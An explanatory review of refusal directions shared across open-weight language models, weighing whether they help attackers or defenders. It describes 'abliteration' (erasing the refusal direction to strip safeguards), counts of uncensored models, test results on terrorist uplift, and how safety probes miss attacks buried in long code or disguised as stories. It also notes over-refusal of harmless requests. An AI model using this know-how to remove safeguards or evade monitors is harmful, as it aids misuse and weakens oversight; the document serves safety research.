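# Safety directions shared by open-weight language models, and their use in attack and defence

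## Directions inside language models, and what it means for models to share them

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model through a website or a programming interface, which makes it a closed model. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

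Developers usually train chat models to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found that open-weight models from different companies represent refusal in a similar way. A method for removing refusals can therefore work on many of these models, and so can a method for monitoring, steering or auditing them. Specialists disagree about whether this similarity helps attackers more than defenders, and about whether developers should make their models less alike internally.

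### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way because copies of this open-weight model, which users download more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face, keep working on other people's machines.

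Developers also lose oversight of a model when they release its weights. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts, and filter requests and replies, but anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave the filters out. The safety training inside the weights remains, but it is vulnerable to tampering, meaning any change to a model's internals that weakens its safeguards. One form of tampering is fine-tuning, the further training of a released model on chosen data. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable them. Refusal removal is the narrower term for altering a released model so that it stops declining harmful requests. A model's safety gap is the difference in its dangerous capability with and without safeguards.

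Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders study its internals. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Attackers and defenders both need this kind of access to use the methods described below.

### Activations and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that this list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, and 5,120 in two of the Qwen models from Alibaba. An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

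A direction is a line in that space along which some concept varies. The standard example dates from 2013, when researchers noticed that subtracting a network's list for "queen" from its list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if gender had its own direction. The claim that networks represent concepts this way is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In 2025, 447 new papers used the phrase, up from 11 in 2023.

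In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think the claim that models represent concepts as directions is less precise than its popularity suggests. The strong version, that every concept has a direction, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts have one, is almost impossible to refute. They think such a claim has a definite meaning only when the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the set of texts are all specified. The definition alone can change the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers got 62 to 75% of the stones right when they looked for a direction separating black stones from white ones, but 99% when they looked for one separating "my stones" from "your stones". Lee and colleagues add that each new language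 model has its own space, so finding a direction in one model doesn't guarantee that the next will have it.

### Finding a direction and using it

Researchers usually estimate a direction by the mean difference, which is the average activation for one class of texts minus the average for another. For example, if the activations of a model A have only two numbers, and their average is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the mean difference is (2, 0). The harmfulness direction in this model therefore involves only the first number.

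A direction has two main uses. The first is as a probe, which detects whether a concept is present in the activations. Multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the probe and adding up the products gives a score. In model A the probe can be (1, 0), so the score is the activation's first number. Harmful requests then score about 3 and harmless ones about 1, and a threshold of 2 separates them. The second use is steering, which changes a model's behavior by shifting its activations along a direction. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of a typical harmless request moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), near those of typical harmful requests, and the model may then respond as if the request were harmful.

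Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers it best, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families. The best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, and the best steering direction tended to be closer to the mean difference.

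Model A can illustrate why the best direction for a probe may differ from the best one for steering. Suppose each text adds a random amount *n* to both of its numbers, so that harmful requests sit at (3 + *n*, 1 + *n*) and harmless ones at (1 + *n*, 1 + *n*). If *n* varies a lot, the first number alone no longer separates the two classes well. The first number minus the second separates them perfectly, because it equals 2 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. The best probe is therefore (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the mean difference, (2, 0). For steering, the mean difference is the natural choice, because adding it to a harmless request gives the numbers of a harmful request with the same *n*.

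Sadeghi and Becker did not test refusal, so their result applies to it only by analogy. It is still a reason to be careful with the claim that a direction "works", because a direction that is good for monitoring a model may be mediocre for steering it. An attacker and a defender may want different directions.

### One refusal direction in each of 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the mean difference to study refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, the researchers compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction that largely governed whether the model refused.

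They established this by both adding and erasing the direction. When they added it to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. When they erased the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. These interventions showed that the direction causes refusals, whereas a probe might have detected only something that accompanies them. The direction that most strongly governs whether a model refuses a request is now called the refusal direction, and using a direction to remove refusal is commonly called "abliteration".

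The researchers acknowledged that their measurements were fairly crude. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A reply can avoid such phrases and still be useless to an attacker, so they also had a separate model judge whether each reply was unsafe. The altered models scored almost as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, but consistently worse on a test of truthfulness. The yoga answer is an artificial example of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Any defense that works through the refusal direction has to keep over-refusal low.

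Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and warned that the finding might not hold for larger, later or proprietary models. They were also unsure what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal itself. Later work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), casts doubt on whether one direction covers every kind of refusal.

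### Three senses of "shared"

The 13 models have different refusal directions, although the same method can find them. A hypothetical second model, B, might have an average activation of (2, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the averages gives the right direction in B, (0, 3), just as it gave the right direction in model A, (2, 0). The two directions are perpendicular because the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Model A's probe reads the first number, which is 2 for both classes in B, so it can't tell them apart. Adding model A's steering vector to a harmless request in B moves it from (2, 2) to (4, 2), which leaves the second number, the only one that differs between the classes in B, unchanged.

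A and B have a **shared procedure**, meaning that one method finds a direction in each model, although the directions differ numerically. Arditi and colleagues' result is an example of this kind of sharing, and so is the work of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026). In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, they used one mean-difference procedure to audit 53 behavioral traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Steering could bring out 16 of 19 general personality traits in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. For one trait, the procedure failed in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples the procedure needed.

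The copy that failed between A and B usually can't even be attempted between real models of different families, because their activations can have different lengths and an entry in one list has no fixed counterpart in the other. *PRISM* (2026) notes that a direction cannot simply be copied between a small model and its larger sibling either. Researchers instead use a **transferred direction**, which they find in one model and carry into another with a map fitted between the two sets of activations. To fit the map, they run the same neutral texts through both models and look for a rule that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. Suppose the rule for A and B is that B's first number is A's second number plus 1, and B's second number is 1.5 times A's first number plus 0.5. That rule sends (3, 1) to (2, 5) and (1, 1) to (2, 2). The added constants cancel when one average is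 subtracted from the other, so the direction (2, 0) becomes (0, 3), which is the direction model B needs. To use A's probe on B, researchers map B's activations back into A's terms and score them there.

Such a map may not work, because the neutral texts carry no labels for harmfulness and the map succeeds only if it happens to line up the concept in the two models. If the texts had shown that the first numbers of A and B rise and fall together, and that the second numbers do too, the map would have carried (2, 0) to (2, 0), which is useless in B, and A and B would have shared only the procedure. The experiments have gone reasonably well so far. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, found that steering vectors carried from small models to large ones could keep their effect. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across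 Language Models With Model Stitching*, had more mixed results with vectors that change the language of a reply, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others, even between two models of the same Gemma family. Across families, Sadeghi and Becker found that a transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance detection performance of the receiving model's own probe. Steering vectors tended to lose more, although most of those comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

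The strictest sense of sharing is that the **same vector works unchanged**. This happens mainly among close relatives, such as a base model and the versions its developer or others train from it. Imagine that fine-tuning turns model A into a successor whose averages are (3, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The mean difference is now (2, 1), which has rotated about 27 degrees from (2, 0). The old probe still reads the first number and still finds 3 and 1. Tsatsos observed much the same in real models. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, without any change, to two successors of each. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC moved by no more than 0.027 on the main set of prompts. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless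 one; 0.5 is guessing.)

Even two versions of the same model may not share a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports on two versions of one model that had learned bad behavior from different data, one from insecure code and the other from bad medical advice. Erasing the first version's "misalignment direction" from the second made the second behave worse.

These distinctions matter for attack and defense because they determine how much work each new model takes. If the same vector works unchanged, an auditor or attacker who already has it needs no new examples. If the direction has to be transferred, they need access to both models and enough neutral text to fit the map. If the models share only a procedure, someone has to collect labeled examples and run them through every model. That is little work for a method as simple as the mean difference, so even the loosest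 kind of sharing raises the question of whether it helps attackers or defenders.

### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of international relations use the term offense-defense balance for the relative ease of attacking and defending, and they have applied it to machine guns and cyberweapons. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended the idea to scientific knowledge, asking whether publishing a piece of it helps those who would cause harm more than those who would prevent it. They were writing after OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019. Many AI researchers argued for openness at the time by analogy with computer security, where people routinely publish software flaws.

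Publication gives attackers little if they could have discovered the knowledge themselves or picked it up from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a popular version of this argument for publishing, that some other research group would soon have published the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Defenders also gain little from a warning about something they already knew.

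Some publications give attackers everything they need, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Ready-made code extends that zone to people with less skill. Attackers can also use knowledge meant for defence, for example by studying a detection system in order to evade it. Directions are an extreme case, because an attacker can erase the same vector that a defender uses to strengthen refusal.

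The analogy with software fails when we ask whether an effective defense exists and can reach everyone who needs it. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver the fix to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, where the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building. An open-weight model seems closer to the locks. Its developer can release a safer successor, but the old copies stay as they are, and anyone who wants the weaker version can keep it.

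Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were considering misuse such as faked voices and machine-written disinformation, and they left out every benefit of openness other than security. Their conclusion therefore does not settle the case of shared directions, though the questions they asked apply well to it.

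There are four main views on what shared directions mean for safety. The first is that they favor attackers, because a single method defeats the safeguards of many models. One altered copy can then reach many users, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes of tampering in general. The second is that they favor defenders and auditors, who can use the same regularity to build monitors that work inside many models. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), such monitors often catch trouble earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. The third, which Arditi and colleagues held about their own discovery, is that shared directions change little because anyone could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The fourth is that developers should make safety representations less alike, or at least harder to capture in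 one direction, for instance by training models on more varied refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) presents such training as a way to weaken attacks that target a single direction.

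## The view that shared directions favour attackers

People who think that shared directions favour attackers argue first that attackers can rely on each other's work. Once someone has worked out how to remove refusals from one language model, nobody has to work it out again for other models that represent refusal in a similar way. Most attackers don't even have to apply the method, because one person can modify a model and publish it for others to download without knowing how it works. Neither the model's developer nor the person who modified it can recall the copies that others make.

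*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, notes that refusal training teaches a model not to use some of what it knows, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who downloads the model and removes the refusals can reach it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that open models would probably undermine most of the defenses against AI risks proposed by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, because those defenses assume that bad actors can't get a model's weights. The essay also describes open models as a public good and doesn't support regulating them today, so people can hold this view without wanting to stop open releases.

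### The cost of one more model

The argument about labor can be put as a formula. Suppose that F is the number of hours it takes to devise a method, N is the number of models it works on, and m is the number of hours of work on each model. The average cost per model is then

F/N + m

Suppose, with invented figures, that devising a method takes 1,000 hours (F) and using it to modify one model takes 1 hour (m). If the method works on only one model, modifying that model takes 1,001 hours in total. If it works on 500 models, modifying all of them takes 1,500 hours, or 3 hours per model. If every model needed its own method, modifying all 500 would take 500,500 hours.

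Models don't have to be very similar for the argument to hold. If the 500 models fell into ten groups and each group needed its own method, devising the methods would take 10,000 hours, or 20 per model. With the hour needed to apply a method, the total would be 21 hours per model. That is seven times the 3 hours needed when all the models share one method, but about a fiftieth of the 1,001 hours needed when each model requires its own.

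As N grows, the average falls toward m but never below it. The size of m depends on how much the models share and is smallest when the same vector works unchanged. For anyone starting today, F is close to zero because researchers have already published the method. For a person who downloads a finished model, both F and m are zero.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of modified models on Hugging Face, provides the best evidence on how small m has become. Removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool automated the search for refusal directions and the change to the weights. People published about 89 newly modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. One account modified models from 72 families in 79 days.

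The tool probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, which leaves roughly 150 a month from other or unknown methods, well above the old average of 89. Some of those 150 may have been made with the tool, since about a fifth of the modified models in the survey carry no sign of how their makers modified them. A rise may also have begun earlier, which the old average wouldn't show.

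A more basic problem is that the formula averages over many models, while most attackers need only one. Someone who already has a capable model without refusals gains nothing when a stranger modifies 499 others. Shared directions help that person when a better model comes out, because the method for removing its refusals is ready on the day of release. How much this helps depends on how capable new open-weight models are. *The Open-Weight Problem* puts them about three months behind the best closed models on average, and the February essay 6 to 12 months. On either estimate, abilities now available only through a company's servers could soon be available for download, with a known way to remove the refusals. A full comparison would also need the cost of other kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning, which may be just as cheap.

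### Counting modified models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for published models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words that often indicate missing safeguards, such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". He excluded image generators and other systems that don't write text. By September 9, 2025, he had found 8,608 repositories (pages that store a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

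New repositories appeared faster and faster, especially in the second half of 2024, although growth seemed to slow shortly before the count ended. Sokhansanj links the faster growth to the release of popular new models and the slowdown to a shortage of them. If he is right, the people who modify models are keeping pace with the developers, as would be expected if shared directions favour attackers.

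Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of these models, with no figures for 837 of the repositories. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Downloads are also an unreliable measure of how many people use the models, because someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine each week may download it each time, while a file that friends pass around leaves no record on Hugging Face. Five accounts supplied 61% of the downloads, so a few people do seem able to serve almost everyone else, as the argument about labor assumes.

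The total of 8,608 is hard to interpret because it comes from a keyword search. The keywords included "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay", so the search could pick up a model trained for interactive fiction whose refusals still work. It also counted copies. The busiest account, with 1,593 of the repositories, mainly repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. The search missed models with innocuous names and descriptions, and everything on other sites. It did not distinguish models modified through a refusal direction from fine-tuned ones, so the total can't measure how often anyone has exploited a shared direction.

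A later count by 10a Labs addresses some of these problems. The lab searched for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026, found 17,727 candidates, and used a language model to sort them, which rejected 30.3% as false hits. Of the rest, 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were repackaged copies. No person checked the sorting, so these figures are also uncertain. Still, a raw total appears to exaggerate the number of times someone has removed a model's safeguards by a factor of three or more.

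The copies fairly directly support the claim that nobody can recall a modified model, at least once it is popular enough for others to copy. Other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, and had made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one account. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies survived elsewhere.

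The 2025 census and the 2026 count can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the researchers searched for different words and sorted the results differently. But Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. The site held 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), so the modified models and copies that 10a Labs counted would be less than half a percent of the total. That small share is unlikely to reassure people who hold the attacker view, since an attacker can find a modified model by searching for one.

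### What the modified models agree to do

A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse requests, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Some requests were for help with crimes that could injure people, while others were sensitive mainly under Chinese rules, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A high compliance rate therefore includes some answers that many people would be glad to have.

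*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test aimed at a narrower danger. It was published by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online. The nonprofit's executive director, Adam Hadley, is among the clearest advocates of the attacker view. He calls this "a control problem as much as a safety one", because developers may be releasing models they can't control afterwards. A terrorist group doesn't need to build an AI system if it can take an open-weight model, remove the safeguards with free tools, and run it offline where nobody can monitor it. Hadley doesn't want to ban open models.

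His organization collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models in a pilot published in July 2026. Each response answered a single question based on a way terrorists might use AI. About a third of the responses gave what the testers called usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could easily find with a web search. Two of the models were open-weight models with their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

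Those two figures leave little doubt that refusal removal worked on these models. They are weaker evidence of how much it adds, because models with their safeguards in place also gave a lot of help. Only 57% of all responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42% without any tampering, so many attackers could apparently get help by lying about their purpose. Two unmodified models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom alongside the modified ones.

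The small pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organization has catalogued, all in English. If the responses were split evenly, each modified model gave only about 90. The testers ended each conversation after the first answer, so they treat their results as a minimum. That is probably right for ordinary models, which a persistent user can often get to comply. But a model that already complies with every request can't score any higher, so longer conversations would probably shrink the gap between modified and ordinary models. The figures of 89% and 100% also measure only how often the models complied, not whether their instructions were correct.

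Hadley's position is another reason for caution. The organization he runs designed and paid for the benchmark, published the results, and offers to help developers build its categories into their own tests. The results could still be right, but an independent replication would be useful.

### From availability to harm

In April 2026, researchers demonstrated modified models to members of the US Congress. Andy Ogles, who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, said afterwards that easy access "just increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this", in remarks published by the House Homeland Security Committee. He is surely right, but there is much less evidence on whether that person then does more damage than they would have done otherwise.

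Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They are good evidence that violent people use AI, but they do not show how many attackers used a modified open-weight model, and some of the best-known cases involved closed products. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. That account does not involve removing refusals. OpenAI had noticed a possible threat but failed to contact the local police, although its safety team had recommended doing so.

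The cases that people cite for modified models are weaker. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a post in a pro-ISIS chatroom by someone who claimed to have asked an AI program how much explosive an attack would need. The person also claimed that a paid version could give instructions for making explosives, but researchers who tested the platform could not confirm this. According to NPR, the person called the AI "uncensored", but a platform with a paid version sounds more like a hosted service than a model on someone's own computer. NPR also reports that a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get an AI model to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool for removing refusals. Neither case shows that a crime followed.

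10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 programs that used or recommended modified models. Its automated sorting classed a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious, which is evidence of the programmers' intentions but doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. The timing also fits poorly with the cost argument, because new programs began to multiply in mid-2025, before the automated tool increased the supply of modified models. The rise coincided with the spread of an easier way to install them. One family of modified models powered 30% of the programs. Convenience seems to have mattered more to these programmers than having hundreds of models to choose from.

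*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on cybercrime. The researchers drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to start. Unskilled criminals got more from ready-made scripts than from AI coding assistants. Most people who adopted AI used mainstream products, and the researchers thought that others had overstated the role of models with bypassed safeguards as hacking instructors, partly because newcomers value learning from other hackers. However, they found encouraging evidence that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. This gives some support to the view that shared directions favour attackers, because criminals have a reason to remove safeguards that hold them back.

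*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that AI makes some terrorist work more efficient, such as producing propaganda and researching targets, but finds little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities. Terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a Swiss timer sold to remind drivers when their parking would expire. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has never shown a serious ability to use them, because making and deploying them is hard even for people who have the information. The paper also cites Barack Obama's 2009 warning about terrorist cyberattacks. Nobody has yet been able to attribute a destructive one to a terrorist organization with confidence.

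This history is a good reason to distrust predictions that rest only on what a technology could do. But the authors were writing about generative AI in general, and a modified open-weight model fits their description of an attractive tool fairly well. It is free, runs on ordinary hardware, and takes little skill to use once someone else has removed the refusals. Their argument is therefore stronger against predictions of AI-designed weapons than against predictions that modified models will be used for everyday planning, where they already accept that AI can save time. Broekaert and Clarke, in a study of Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, likewise expect AI to make the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, but they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

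The shortage of documented cases is also hard to interpret. A company that runs a chatbot may have a record of what an attacker asked, but investigators may find no record of a model run on a laptop unless they find the laptop. Public cases will therefore overrepresent closed products. This makes the absence of confirmed attacks with modified models less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that such attacks have happened. NPR also mentions harmless reasons for some of the demand for models without refusals. Security researchers use them in their work, and police may use them to simulate attacks.

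Most people who hold the attacker view worry more about models that will be released over the next few years than about those on Hugging Face today, and past cases can't establish what future models will do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gives one reason to think the danger will stay manageable. In an exchange quoted in the February essay, he expects governments and companies to have far stronger closed models by the time an open-weight model could help a group build a biological weapon. Those closed models could probably detect the group and stop it, he says, but he adds that he isn't confident in this prediction. The essay's author replies that this defense would require monitoring users of open models worldwide, and that no such system exists even though AI is already beginning to help with biological weapons.

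## The view that shared directions favour defenders and auditors

The argument about labor applies to defenders too. If a method for removing refusals can be reused on hundreds of models, a method for detecting harmful requests can be reused on them too. For defenders, F in the formula F/N + m is the time it takes to devise a monitor, and m is the time it takes to fit the monitor to one more model. Defenders may gain more from reuse than attackers. Most attackers need only one capable model without refusals, whereas a company that hosts open-weight models for customers may offer hundreds and has to protect all of them.

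Shared directions have four main defensive uses: monitoring requests, steering a model toward refusal, applying work on a small model to a larger one, and testing what a model can do without its safeguards. Some people also argue that defenders need models that don't refuse, and this argument became more persuasive after an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Monitoring requests

A host can have a second language model read every conversation, but this may double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe covering every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic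 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a monitor for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reply, a probe scores each token. If the score passes a threshold, a second model, trained from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the second model at 45%, to decide whether to block the reply. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm only triggers the second model's check.

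The probe's score can jump on a single odd word, so the system smooths it with a moving average:

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous average

Suppose α is 0.5, the average starts at 0 and the threshold is 5. If one token scores 8 and the tokens around it score 0, the average rises to 4 and then falls to 2 at the next token. If three tokens in a row score 8, the average rises to 4, 6 and then 7, crossing the threshold at the second token.

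Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second model, and the system flagged 50. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design in which a language model read everything. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 were dangerous, but even if all were harmless, the system would have wrongly stopped only one exchange in 2,000. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get around it and found one serious weakness, but no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

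The second model matters because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the models that read the text did. The probe and the second model also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two models that both read the text.

Google DeepMind's probes look for requests to help with cyberattacks, and the simple versions failed on long prompts. One that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks that researchers had buried in large amounts of code. If 20 consecutive tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score 8 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.0002, which is too low for any useful threshold to catch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* selects a version that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which is 8 in this example. That version missed 3% of the buried attacks.

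The selected probe had an error of 2.64% on the researchers' overall measure, slightly worse than the 2.04% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the same prompts at more than 10,000 times the cost. When Flash handled the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than either achieved alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The overall measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which lowers both error figures. The probe missed 42% of the attacks that another language model had disguised as stories, and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Google has nevertheless put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

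Both companies trained their probes on closed models that they run themselves. Their results are good evidence that a probe can protect a large service cheaply, but they don't test whether one monitor works on many models. The case for portability is partly that any host of an open-weight model can use the same procedure to collect examples and train a probe. It also relies on findings such as Tsatsos's, that a probe for harmful requests kept working on a model's successors without any change. A host that relies on an old probe still has to check it on each new model, because a monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms, and the host may take that to mean there were no harmful requests.

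### Steering toward refusal

A host can also use directions to make a model refuse more. Adding the refusal direction to every request makes the model refuse harmless ones too, as Gemma 7B did when asked about yoga. Conditional activation steering, which Bruce W. Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, adds the direction only when it detects a chosen condition.

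The method needs two directions, one to detect the condition and one to trigger refusal. For example, a bank might want its chatbot to decline requests for medical advice. In an imaginary model with two numbers per activation, the first number is 3 for medical requests and 1 for all others. The second number starts at 1 for every request, and the model refuses when it is above 2. The host checks whether the first number is above 2 and, if it is, adds (0, 2). A medical request moves from (3, 1) to (3, 3), and the model declines it. A question about mortgages stays at (1, 1), and the model answers it.

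The host uses one direction to detect the condition and another to produce the refusal, so it can choose the best probe for the first and the best steering vector for the second. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe and the best steering vector usually differ, which is a bigger problem for a defense that uses one direction for both jobs.

The method can't be more accurate than the condition that triggers it, though. Google's selected probe missed 8.6% of short, undisguised requests for help with attacks and flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate questions about security. A model using an equally accurate condition would answer the missed requests and refuse the flagged questions, even if the steering worked perfectly. A host that has detected a forbidden request could block the reply instead. Steering lets the model decline in its own words, which is better for the customer but probably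 adds little safety.

### From small models to larger ones

Researchers can try ideas quickly and with little compute on a small model. If they can then transfer a direction from it to a larger model, they don't have to repeat the work. Two papers from 2025 tested this using the same kind of map as the rule that connected models A and B.

Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens of text to fit a map from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. Fitting a map took 200 minutes on average on one machine. They computed steering vectors in the small model, mapped them to the large one, and compared their effects with those of vectors computed in the large model itself. The comparison covered 13 tasks in which the model chooses between two answers, for instance on whether it would pursue its goals in secret, and measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. The correlation between the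 effects of the two sets of vectors ranged from 0.73, for a task on preferring short-term rewards, to 0.98, for a task on whether the model believes that humans are watching it.

Those numbers are encouraging, and several of the tasks are close to what a safety auditor would want to examine. But both models come from one family and use the same tokens, and the larger has only about four times as many weights. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million weights could steer one with 70 billion, and whether the method works between families. They also found that a vector affecting refusal kept its effect when transferred between the two models, so attackers can save work in the same way.

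Chen and colleagues tried more kinds of transfer between pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They fitted one map from the small model to the large one and another back, and trained each to undo the other. On average over eight sets of texts, a probe transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. However, probes built from a handful of a model's features transferred poorly when classifying computer code or languages, unless they were retrained.

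Steering gave more uneven results, for example with vectors meant to control the language of a reply. Gemma-2 9B answered 83% of prompts in German when steered with the German vector from Gemma-2 2B, compared with 85% when steered with its own. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. For Italian, they were 56% with the transferred vector and 7% with the model's own, so a model's own vector isn't always a sensible standard. Vectors for languages that are common on the web generally transferred better than those for rare ones.

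This pattern suggests that a safety monitor may transfer badly between models, because researchers fit the maps on ordinary text, in which dangerous subjects may be as rare as Greek. In the GPT-2 pair, features that track sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Harmfulness is a matter of meaning, so a defender can't assume that it will transfer well. Vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause was the special markers that separate turns in a chat, which don't appear in the web text used to fit the map. If they are right, a map for a chat model needs chats in its training data, and Bello and colleagues did include some for their chat models.

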